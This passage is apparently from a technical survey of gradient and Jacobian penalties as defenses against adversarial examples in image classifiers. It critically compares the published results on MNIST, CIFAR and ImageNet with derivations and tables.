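3. Compute the weight gradient again at $\hat{x}$, subtract the first weight gradient, divide by $\phi$ and multiply by $\lambda$.

In the one-weight example, a step of 0.01 times the input gradient moves the input to 1.02 and the weight gradient from 1 to 1.0608. The estimate for the penalty term is then 0.608, close to the exact 0.6. If we add the gradient of the ordinary loss and collect terms, the full update follows

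$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\Big)\nabla_w J(x) + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,\nabla_w J(\hat{x}).$$

This is a weighted mixture of training on the clean image and training on an FGSM image. The two have equal weight when $\lambda$ is half of $\phi$. When $\lambda$ equals $\phi$, the clean image drops out, and Ororbia and colleagues say this is what Lyu and colleagues actually trained on. In practice, the method penalizes the gradient at the image when the step $\phi$ is tiny, and it is adversarial training when $\phi$ is as large as the attacker's budget.

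### Early experiments

Lyu and colleagues mainly showed that the method improves clean accuracy at the penalty strengths they used. On MNIST, training with L2 perturbations lowered the error of a fully connected network from 0.94% to 0.78% (compared with 0.84% for FGSM training) and that of a convolutional network from 0.45% to 0.39%. On CIFAR-10, the error of a small convolutional network fell from 12.93% to 12.28%.

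Their evidence for robustness is much weaker, because they tested it only with Gaussian noise. Under strong noise, the convolutional MNIST network's error fell from 20.2% to 14.4%, but the CIFAR-10 network's barely changed, from 16.88% to 16.80%. They also estimated how often random noise produces an adversarial example, found that it almost never does, and concluded that worries about adversarial examples were somewhat overcautious. That may be true of examples that arise by chance, but attackers search for them deliberately.

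Ororbia and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and attacked each with FGSM images made from its own gradients. With a step of 0.1 per pixel, the undefended network's accuracy was 10.8%. An L1 penalty on the weights raised it to 30.1%, and the L1 version of DataGrad raised it to 83.7%. DataGrad also improved accuracy on clean images, from 98.0% to 98.8%.

However, this success is little evidence about the effect of penalizing the gradient at the image. The best of these networks used $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\phi = 0.1$, so its updates were nine parts clean training and one part training on FGSM images with a step of 0.1, the same step as in the test. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.01, networks trained with steps of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 had accuracies of 55.2%, 85.8% and 94.3% on attack images made for the undefended network. If only the derivative at the training image mattered,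 these three networks should have been about equally robust. Most of the benefit apparently came from measuring the loss at a distance from the image.

The version with a squared L2 norm reached only 17.6% in the same test, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\phi = 0.1$. Its step is proportional to the gradient, so the step was probably very short on images that the network already classified well.

### Attacks made for other networks

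In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) evaluated double backpropagation itself as a defense, as far as they knew for the first time. They came to it from research on explaining what networks do, which often uses the input gradient as a map of the pixels that matter to a prediction. These maps tend to be noisy. They suspected that noisy gradients and adversarial vulnerability had a common cause, and that penalizing the gradient would help with both.

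They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, converted to grayscale) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared the penalty with no defense, with adversarial training on FGSM images at a budget of 0.3, and with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first.

To choose $\lambda$, they trained networks with a range of values and kept only those with at least 97% of the normal accuracy on validation images. From these they picked the network with the highest accuracy on FGSM images made for other models. They therefore selected for resistance to transferred attacks, without considering how vulnerable each network was to attacks using its own gradients.

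Against transferred FGSM images, the penalized networks did well on all three datasets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the value used in training, and the penalty was generally better above that. Against images made from their own gradients, the penalized networks remained vulnerable. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) reports that their accuracy fell more slowly than that of undefended networks as the budget grew, but faster than that of adversarially trained ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez's conclusion that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training" therefore holds only if the attacker has no access to the network or a good copy of it. On SVHN, the two defenses together worked better than either alone, except against images made for a gradient-penalized network, which fooled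 every network.

Ross took this last fact as a sign that the penalty does not merely mask gradients. The distilled networks did mask them. On MNIST and notMNIST, their gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. Adversarial images made for another network still fooled the distilled networks easily. The penalized networks' gradients, by contrast, pointed toward changes that fool any classifier, which is decent evidence that the gradients stayed informative. Since FGSM takes only one step, this result doesn't show how much larger a perturbation a determined attacker would need.

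### Did the altered images still show the same digit?

When Ross and Doshi-Velez ran stronger attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, the images made for penalized networks often looked like the target digit. For example, a 0 altered to be classified as a 6 might resemble a 6. Counting this as a misclassification would be misleading, so they ran a pilot study with 11 people.

Each subject saw 30 altered images, either MNIST digits or SVHN house numbers. The MNIST attack changes a few pixels at a time, and the SVHN attack repeats small gradient-sign steps toward the target label. Every image had made the attacked network predict that target. Without knowing the original digit, subjects named the most plausible and second most plausible labels. In the table, a mistake counts as reasonable if the subject found the target plausible or could not recognize any digit in the image.

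| Subjects' judgment | Undefended | Distilled | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target most plausible | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: target most plausible | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The differences are in the expected direction, and subjects described many of the penalized network's images as "actually fairly convincing". But the study was small, and the penalized network's advantage over the undefended one in unreasonable mistakes could be due to chance (p = 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN). Ross and Doshi-Velez also left out adversarially trained networks and used a slightly different penalty, on the gradient of the cross-entropy with a uniform guess instead of the true label.

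Even taken at face value, the MNIST figures show that the penalized network was still quite vulnerable. More than half of its mistakes seemed unreasonable to a person, which makes them adversarial examples in the ordinary sense.

The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while FGSM adversarial training nearly tripled it. However, strongly penalized networks also took longer to reach a high accuracy.

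### A controlled comparison on CIFAR-10

Under the linear approximation, a gradient penalty and adversarial training should give the same results if the budget is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by training many copies of a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, changing only the training method and its strength. The methods were penalties on the L1 and L2 norms of the input gradient, training on one-step L-infinity and L2 attacks, training on seven-step PGD attacks, and the penalty that Hein and Andriushchenko proposed for the derivatives of the logits. They then attacked all the networks with PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

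As predicted, each penalty closely matched the adversarial training that the theory pairs it with in gradient size, vulnerability and clean accuracy. All the loss-gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training, including PGD, offered practically the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The logit penalty gave a worse trade-off at high strengths. A network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of the training method.

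The choice between the L1 and L2 norms for the penalty also made little difference. Lyu and colleagues had objected that an L1 penalty treats some directions of the gradient differently from others, but in these networks the two norms were nearly proportional, so training that reduced one also reduced the other.

The most informative result is that PGD training had no advantage. PGD should find a stronger attack than a single step does wherever the loss curves noticeably within the perturbation budget, so the loss of these networks must have been close to linear over that distance. But the budget was less than a sixth of the usual 8/255, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for larger perturbations.

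### Larger images and unseen images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs in networks at the start of training. The proof covers a wide range of fully connected and convolutional feedforward networks, almost regardless of their design, but not residual networks. To test whether this relationship holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so the theory predicts a gradient norm eight times as large.

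After ordinary training, gradient norms and vulnerability still grew roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, while clean accuracy stayed the same. The enlarged images contain no new information, so the extra vulnerability comes from the network, not the task. PGD training reduced this growth with almost no loss of accuracy at low strengths, but accuracy began to fall around the strength at which the growth had nearly disappeared.

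Real detail in images is worth keeping, even though shrinking them before classification might seem safer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into 12 broad classes. Networks with PGD training achieved a much better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on shrunken ones.

During PGD training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, a network tends to return to the steep gradients it had at the start of training. A gradient penalty has the same weakness, since it too acts only on training images. A small penalty value at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the gradients are small on the images an attacker will choose.

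They also found that long training harms robustness. From about the fortieth pass through the data, the test loss rose even though the test error kept falling, and vulnerability rose with the loss. Stopping early was a mild defense, but it gave up the last few points of accuracy.

### A cheaper penalty for ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, set out to make the penalty practical for large networks, where they found double backpropagation too slow. Like Ororbia and colleagues, they replaced the second derivative with a finite difference, but they applied it to the loss and not to the weight gradient. They first compute the input gradient and scale it to length one, which gives a direction $d$. They then approximate the penalty by

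$$\|\nabla_x J(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{J(x+hd)-J(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

with a step $h$ of 0.01, and backpropagate through the right-hand side while holding $d$ fixed. This takes two ordinary rounds of backpropagation. Compared with double backpropagation, it was about 10% faster on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10.

They also gave a reason for squaring the norm. Suppose the attacker has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, but maximizes the loss minus $\|\delta\|_2^2/(2c)$. If the loss is linear, the best choice is $\delta = c\,g$, which raises this objective by $\tfrac{c}{2}\|g\|_2^2$ over its value at $\delta = 0$. This increase is the squared penalty, with $\lambda = c$.

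On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman compared a squared L1 penalty with seven-step PGD adversarial training. They ran four attacks on 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but another attack found it for a significant share, so evaluating with PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

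| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

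The network trained on attacks of size 2/255 was more accurate than the one trained with the stronger penalty, on clean images and at both attack budgets, so Finlay and Oberman are generous in calling the penalty competitive with adversarial training. The penalty's advantage is speed, because training with it took less than half as long. Still, it raised accuracy at 8/255 from 1.1% to 41.3% and lowered clean accuracy by less than five points, a far better result than the layer-wise penalty had achieved.

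On ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on four consumer graphics cards. Ordinary training took 20.3 hours, and training with a squared L2 penalty took 32.6 to 33.9 hours. They note that earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had needed dozens or hundreds of graphics cards for more than a week, so they could not run a direct comparison.

On ImageNet, a classification counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. By this lenient measure, the stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7%. At 8/255, the penalized network had a robust accuracy of only 4.1%. In 2024, a gradient penalty on networks with smooth activation functions came much closer to matching adversarial training on ImageNet.

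### Where the equivalence breaks down

The linear approximation ignores how the loss bends between the image and the edge of the budget. If $C$ is the largest curvature of the loss in that region, an L2 attack of size $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by at most

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_2 + \tfrac12 C \epsilon^2 .$$

The penalty reduces only the first term. The second grows with the square of the budget, and the two are equal at $\epsilon = 2\|g\|_2/C$. If the gradient has length 1 and the curvature is 2, then at a budget of 0.1 the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.01, so the gradient accounts for most of the increase in loss. If a penalty cuts the gradient to 0.1 without changing the curvature, both terms are 0.01. Reducing the gradient therefore also shortens the distance over which it predicts what an attacker can do, if the curvature stays the same.

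Finlay and Oberman turn this into a condition for robustness. They use a loss that is negative when the classification is correct and zero at the decision boundary. An image is safe from every attack of size $\epsilon$ if its loss is below zero by more than $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient plus the largest error of the linear approximation within $\epsilon$. A small gradient alone is not enough, because the loss might already be close to zero at the image or curve upward away from it.

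They could only estimate the largest error by sampling, so their figures are not guarantees. For the stronger penalty on CIFAR-10, the estimate implied an error of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but the attacks reached 58.7%.

They also suggested that their finite difference keeps the approximation error small because it compares the loss at two separate points. Those points are very close together, though. In the L-infinity version, a step of 0.01 spreads over the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and changes each by about 0.00018, roughly 1/170 of an 8/255 budget if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ororbia and colleagues had taken steps of up to 0.1 per pixel, which may explain why their step size mattered so much.

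Experiments also show that the gradient penalty is roughly equivalent to adversarial training only for small perturbations. At 1.3/255, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could not distinguish the penalty's results from those of PGD training. At 2/255, Finlay and Oberman's stronger penalty was within two points of the best adversarially trained network. At 8/255, it was almost 13 points behind the network trained at that budget, although its clean accuracy was seven points higher. The two studies use different networks and penalty strengths, so they don't establish an exact limit, but for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 the equivalence clearly fails somewhere below the standard budget of 8/255. Defending against larger perturbations requires controlling the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

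## Penalizing the Jacobian of the class scores

A network's logits can change steeply even where the gradient of its loss is small. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of class $k$'s logit with respect to the image, and $p_k$ the probability that the network gives to that class. For the cross-entropy loss and the correct class $y$, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(g_k - g_y).$$

The factors $p_k$ are the reason why confidence shrinks the loss gradient. The contributions of the wrong classes can also cancel. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 and each of two wrong classes 0.01, which corresponds to a margin of about 4.6. The image has only two pixels, and the logit gradients are

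$$g_1 = (0, 0), \qquad g_2 = (3, 0), \qquad g_3 = (-3, 0),$$

where class 1 is correct. The wrong classes contribute $(0.03, 0)$ and $(-0.03, 0)$ to the loss gradient, which add up to zero. Double backpropagation would find nothing to reduce here. Yet if the logits are linear, changing the first pixel by about 1.5 in either direction changes the label.

A penalty on the Jacobian $G$, the matrix with rows $g_1, g_2, g_3$, includes both slopes. The squared Frobenius norm of $G$ is $0 + 9 + 9 = 18$. The drawback is that computing the Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

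### Probabilities, logits or differences between logits

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, penalized the Jacobian of the probabilities that come out of the softmax:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| \frac{\partial p(x_i)}{\partial x} \right\|_F^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of training images. They wanted to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. According to their theory, this gap is small if every training image lies far from the decision boundary, and the distance is at least $\sqrt{2}$ times the smallest gap between the correct class's output and another's, divided by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian near the image. The spectral norm would therefore have been the natural thing to penalize, but training on it requires a singular value decomposition for every image. The Frobenius norm is much easier to compute,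 and with ten classes it is at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large.

A penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities shrinks as the network becomes more confident, just as a penalty on the loss gradient does. In the example above, the squared norm of the probabilities' Jacobian is 0.0018, one ten-thousandth of the value for the logits.

Hein and Andriushchenko penalized the differences between the logits' gradients. Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the label nor the probabilities, so only the differences matter for the decision. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty is, up to a constant factor, the sum over all pairs of classes

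$$\sum_{j<k} \|g_j - g_k\|_2^2 .$$

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, returned to the plain Jacobian but computed it from the logits, so confidence does not weaken the penalty:

$$\|G\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|g_k\|_2^2 .$$

They sum this over the images, take the square root, multiply it by $\lambda$ and add it to the cross-entropy loss.

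Jakubovitz and Giryes present their penalty as both cheaper and more effective than the cross-Lipschitz one, but the two are nearly the same. Expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_{j<k} \|g_j - g_k\|_2^2 = K \sum_{k} \|g_k\|_2^2 - \Big\| \sum_k g_k \Big\|_2^2 .$$

In the example, both sides equal 54. If we add a slope of $(4, 0)$ to all three logits, the cross-Lipschitz penalty stays at 54 while the Jacobian penalty rises from 18 to 66, although no prediction changes. But a network with a linear last layer can remove such a shared slope without changing its predictions, by subtracting the average of the last layer's weight rows from each row. After that, the two penalties differ only by the factor $K$, which a different $\lambda$ can compensate for.

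The same identity weakens the argument that the cross-Lipschitz penalty is slow to compute. Jakubovitz and Giryes count $K(K-1)/2$ differences for this penalty, which is 45 for ten classes and 4,950 for a hundred, and they left it out of their experiments on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) because it ran too slowly. But the right-hand side of the identity requires only the $K$ gradients that their own penalty uses.

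Sokolić and colleagues measured accuracy on new images and mostly compared the penalty with weight decay. With 1,000 training images from MNIST, the Jacobian penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 94.0% to 96.0%. With 50,000 images, the gain shrank to a quarter of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to a network with batch normalization (a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs) raised accuracy from 60.9% to 66.2% with 2,500 images and from 87.4% to 89.0% with 50,000. A mild Jacobian penalty thus need not reduce accuracy on clean images, and it can improve it when training data are scarce.

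Sokolić and colleagues also found that as they added layers to MNIST networks trained without the penalty, the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian fell over the training images but rose over the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found a similar gap between training and test images in loss gradients.

### From the Jacobian to a distance

Jakubovitz and Giryes connect their penalty to the size of the smallest change that fools the network. They start from DeepFool's first-order distance $d^*$, the smallest value over the wrong classes $k$ of the logit gap $f_y(x) - f_k(x)$ divided by $\|g_y - g_k\|_2$. For any two vectors,

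$$\|g_y - g_k\|_2^2 \le 2\left(\|g_y\|_2^2 + \|g_k\|_2^2\right),$$

because the right side exceeds the left by $\|g_y + g_k\|_2^2$. The two squared lengths on the right are part of the sum that makes up $\|G\|_F^2$, so $\|g_y - g_k\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|G\|_F$. Putting this into the denominator gives

$$d^* \ge \frac{\min_{k \neq y} \big(f_y(x) - f_k(x)\big)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|G\|_F}.$$

The cross-entropy loss pushes up the margin in the numerator, and the penalty pushes down the denominator. In the three-class example, the bound is $4.6/(1.41 \times 4.24)$, or about 0.76, which is half the first-order distance. With the shared slope of $(4, 0)$, the bound drops to 0.40, though the boundary has not moved.

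This bound is not a guarantee, because $d^*$ is only an estimate based on gradients at a single point. If the logits change faster a short distance away, the label can flip well before the attacker has moved a distance of $d^*$.

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem does give a guarantee, because it uses the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around the image. Take a ball of radius $R$ in the $p$-norm. The label cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

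$$\min\left\{ R,\; \min_{k \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\max_{x'} \|\nabla f_y(x') - \nabla f_k(x')\|_q} \right\},$$

where $x'$ ranges over the ball and $q$ belongs to the dual norm. The result can never exceed $R$, since nothing is known about the slopes outside the ball, and one may choose whichever $R$ gives the best result. Suppose the margin is 2 and the gradient difference has length 1 at the image but up to $1 + R$ within a distance of $R$. The first-order estimate is 2. The best guarantee is 1, at $R = 1$. A larger ball does worse because it contains steeper slopes, and $R = 2$ guarantees only 0.67.

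The maximum is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper bounds on it for networks with one hidden layer and for classifiers with a Gaussian kernel, and they note that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. For a single hidden layer, their bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global Lipschitz bounds that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. They argue that a global limit is poorly suited to classification, because an ideal classifier is almost flat within each class and changes sharply between classes, and those sharp changes determine the global constant. Their penalty, however, uses the gradients at the training images, as the other two do. Training with it makes a good guarantee more likely, but one still has to compute the bound afterwards.

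### Tests with DeepFool

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained a network normally, then continued training with the penalty. They measured robustness as the length of DeepFool's change to each image divided by the length of the image, averaged over the images. The table gives this relative change alongside clean accuracy.

| Defense | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, relative change | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, relative change |
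|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.44% | 24.03% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.91% | 29.99% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the change that DeepFool needed, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The undefended network apparently had no second phase of training, so longer training may explain some of the accuracy gain. On MNIST, the required change grew by two thirds, and the network made about two thirds more errors on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the relative change rose from 0.61% to 1.55%, and accuracy fell from 59.64% to 59.20%.

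Adding the penalty after normal training worked a little better than using it from the start, which gave 98.35% accuracy and a relative change of 32.89% on MNIST. The other two penalties also did better when added after normal training, and the MNIST figures in the table come from that version. Jakubovitz and Giryes's main comparison uses the weaker results from applying the other two penalties from the start, which makes their own penalty's lead look slightly larger.

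The ranking of the three penalties depends heavily on their strength. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested weaker Jacobian penalties on MNIST. With $\lambda = 0.005$ the network had 98.96% accuracy and a relative change of 23.99%, so the loss-gradient penalty matched its robustness with about half as many clean errors. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it had 98.97% accuracy and a relative change of 26.34%, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty reached 29.99% at almost the same accuracy. The Jacobian penalty therefore has no advantage on MNIST at equal clean accuracy. It leads on CIFAR-10, but the two logit penalties are nearly identical, which suggests that a stronger cross-Lipschitz penalty would have closed most of the gap. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' comparison, though, strong cross-Lipschitz penalties did worse than loss-gradient ones.

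Raising $\lambda$ also stops helping at some point. On CIFAR-10, the relative change peaked at 4.83% with $\lambda = 2$, where accuracy was 86.30%. With $\lambda = 5$, the relative change fell to 4.60% and accuracy to 81.46%. A likely reason is that a very strong penalty shrinks the margins as fast as it shrinks the gradients.

On MNIST, the penalty cut the average Jacobian norm at the test images from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but the change that DeepFool needed grew only by a factor of 1.7. If the margins had stayed the same and the logits were linear, that change should have grown by about the same factor as the norm fell. Part of the difference arises because the slopes steepen on the way to the decision boundary. At the images that DeepFool had altered, the penalized network's Jacobian norm was 75% higher than at the originals, compared with 34% higher for the undefended network.

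Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried the penalty on earlier layers, still taking derivatives with respect to the image. On MNIST, penalizing the second-to-last layer gave a relative change of 28.16%, and penalizing the layer before that gave 23.19%, little better than no defense. Later layers can undo the penalty's effect with larger weights. Gu and Rigazio's layer-wise penalty prevents this by penalizing every layer.

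Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested two other attacks, FGSM and JSMA. JSMA repeatedly changes the single pixel that does most to raise the score of a chosen wrong class. Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy than the other defenses on both datasets. Under JSMA, it gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the loss-gradient penalty did better on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes explain this by the choice of norm. A defense that increases the Euclidean length of the required perturbation does not necessarily increase the number of pixels that JSMA has to change. For example, changing four pixels by 1 and changing 400 pixels by 0.1 both give a perturbation of length 2.

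They did not use PGD in these tests, and their adversarial training was a weak baseline. In a separate experiment on MNIST, they trained on mixtures of clean and DeepFool images. The relative change was 23.73% with 10% DeepFool images but 18.74% with 50%, which was lower than for the undefended network. Training on PGD images had already given much stronger results by then, so the claim that the Jacobian penalty generally beats adversarial training holds only for the version they tested.

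An average of 3.42% is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30, so DeepFool needed changes of length about 1 on average. An attacker who shifts every pixel value by the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255 makes a change of length 1.7. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was probably low, although these lengths don't determine it because the two kinds of attack change images in different directions.

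### Estimating the norm from one random direction

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, removed the need for a backward pass per class. They estimate the squared Frobenius norm as follows:

1. Draw one random number per class from a normal distribution and scale the resulting vector $v$ to length 1.
2. Multiply each logit by its entry in $v$ and add up the products, which gives a single number.
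3. Backpropagate this number to the image. The result is the vector $vG$, a random mixture of the Jacobian's rows.
4. Square the length of $vG$ and multiply it by the number of classes $K$.
5. Average over the batch, multiply by $\lambda/2$, add the result to the loss and backpropagate to the weights.

The factor $K$ is necessary because the squared entries of $v$ add up to 1, so each is $1/K$ on average, and a random mixture contains on average only $1/K$ of the squared norm. Take a network with two classes, two inputs and the Jacobian

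$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|G\|_F^2 = 10.$$

If the random vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $vG = (1.8, 0.8)$, whose squared length is 3.88, and the estimate is $2 \times 3.88 = 7.76$. If it is $(0.8, -0.6)$, then $vG = (2.4, -0.6)$, whose squared length is 6.12, and the estimate is 12.24. These two estimates average exactly 10 because the vectors are perpendicular. With independent random vectors, the average approaches 10 only over many draws. Without the factor of 2, it would approach 5. Hoffman and colleagues' formula for several random vectors leaves out this factor, which is the number of classes, but their algorithm includes it. Someone who implemented the formula on a ten-class problem would train with a penalty ten times weaker than intended.

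An estimate from a single random vector can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues show that, for $K$ classes, its variance divided by the square of its mean is at most $2(K-1)/(K+2)$. For ten classes this is 1.5, which means a typical error of up to 122%. Training averages the estimates over a batch, and with 100 similar and independent images the error falls to about 12%. On MNIST, networks trained with one random vector per image had practically the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as those trained with the exact penalty.

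Training took about 1.3 times as long as normal on MNIST and up to about twice as long for a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. This modest increase made the penalty that Gu and Rigazio had wanted in 2014 practical for problems with many classes. As Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge, Varga and colleagues had used the same method in 2017, but only to improve accuracy on new data.

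The penalty reduces the Jacobian norm far more than the usual regularizers do. The table gives average norms on test images.

| Training | MNIST, accuracy | MNIST, Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
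| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Dropout had the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the largest Jacobian norm, so good accuracy on new images does not require a small Jacobian. The norms depend on the scale of the pixel values and logits, which makes them hard to compare between papers. The unregularized MNIST network of Hoffman and colleagues has a Jacobian norm more than 200 times that of Jakubovitz and Giryes's network, though both classify about 99% of digits correctly.

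### Results under PGD and on ImageNet

Hoffman and colleagues attacked their networks with PGD, in steps of 1/255, and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses an optimizer to look for the smallest change that flips the label. On MNIST, networks with the Jacobian penalty resisted both attacks better than networks with adversarial training, and networks with both defenses did better still. The adversarial training was again mild, using FGSM images with a step of at most 0.01, while PGD could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

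On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results against PGD once accuracy had dropped far. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that PGD overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and that the penalty changes the loss in ways that affect PGD's search. Across their experiments, a suitable $\lambda$ could typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial example with little loss of clean accuracy.

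The measured distances for the ResNet-18 are probably too large. On some images, Carlini and Wagner's attack never fooled the network, however large a change it made. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always replace it with one from another class, so these failures mean that the attack was not working properly. Hoffman and colleagues say that they had not tuned it carefully for this network.

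They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which would have been impractical with the exact method. They ran each of three penalty strengths once and describe the results as preliminary. The penalized networks were more robust than the ordinary one under both attacks, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel for PGD. The penalized networks were no better against random noise, perhaps because the ordinary network already handled it well. The comparison didn't include an adversarially trained network, so it shows that the penalty works at this scale but not whether it is competitive.

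### Matching the norm to the attacker

The Frobenius norm is convenient, but it isn't the norm that describes what an attacker can do. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by $G\delta$. If the attacker has a budget of $\epsilon$ in the $p$-norm and we measure the change in the logits in the $q$-norm, the largest possible change is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \|G\delta\|_q = \epsilon\,\|G\|_{p \to q}.$$

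The operator norm $\|G\|_{p \to q}$ is the largest factor by which $G$ can stretch a vector, with the input measured in the $p$-norm and the output in the $q$-norm. With $p = q = 2$ it is the spectral norm. For a single output, such as the loss, it is the dual norm of the gradient, which is the penalty that corresponds to one-step adversarial training.

*Adversarial training is a form of data-dependent operator norm regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2020) extends this correspondence to the whole Jacobian. The norm depends on the data because $G$ is different at every image. The paper estimates the norm with a power method, which starts from a random direction, multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, rescales it and repeats. Each round turns the direction toward the one the network stretches most, much as PGD does with its repeated gradient steps. The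 correspondence is again between a penalty at the image and an attack within the range where the network is nearly linear.

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, proposed penalizing another norm of the Jacobian, the two-to-infinity norm. They write the Jacobian with one row for each input value and one column for each class. The norm is the length of the longest row, so the penalty acts on whichever single input value has the greatest influence on the logits. The power method can converge to the wrong value for this norm. On a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it returns 1 instead of 2 in about 30% of random starts. Tsyganov and colleagues instead use random vectors of plus and minus ones to estimate the squared length of every row, then compute the exact length of the row with the largest estimate.

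They tested the penalties on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, using a wide 16-layer residual network and a two-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

| Penalty | CIFAR-100, PGD | TinyImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

Under FGSM, the network without a penalty classified 24.4% of the CIFAR-100 images and 30.4% of the TinyImageNet images correctly. With the Frobenius penalty, the figures were almost the same, at 23.5% and 31.1%. Tsyganov and colleagues report that their own penalty improved both clean accuracy and robustness.

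The gains under PGD are consistent but small, and the attack was weak. It used only two steps and a quarter of the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR images, yet more than three quarters of the test images were still misclassified.

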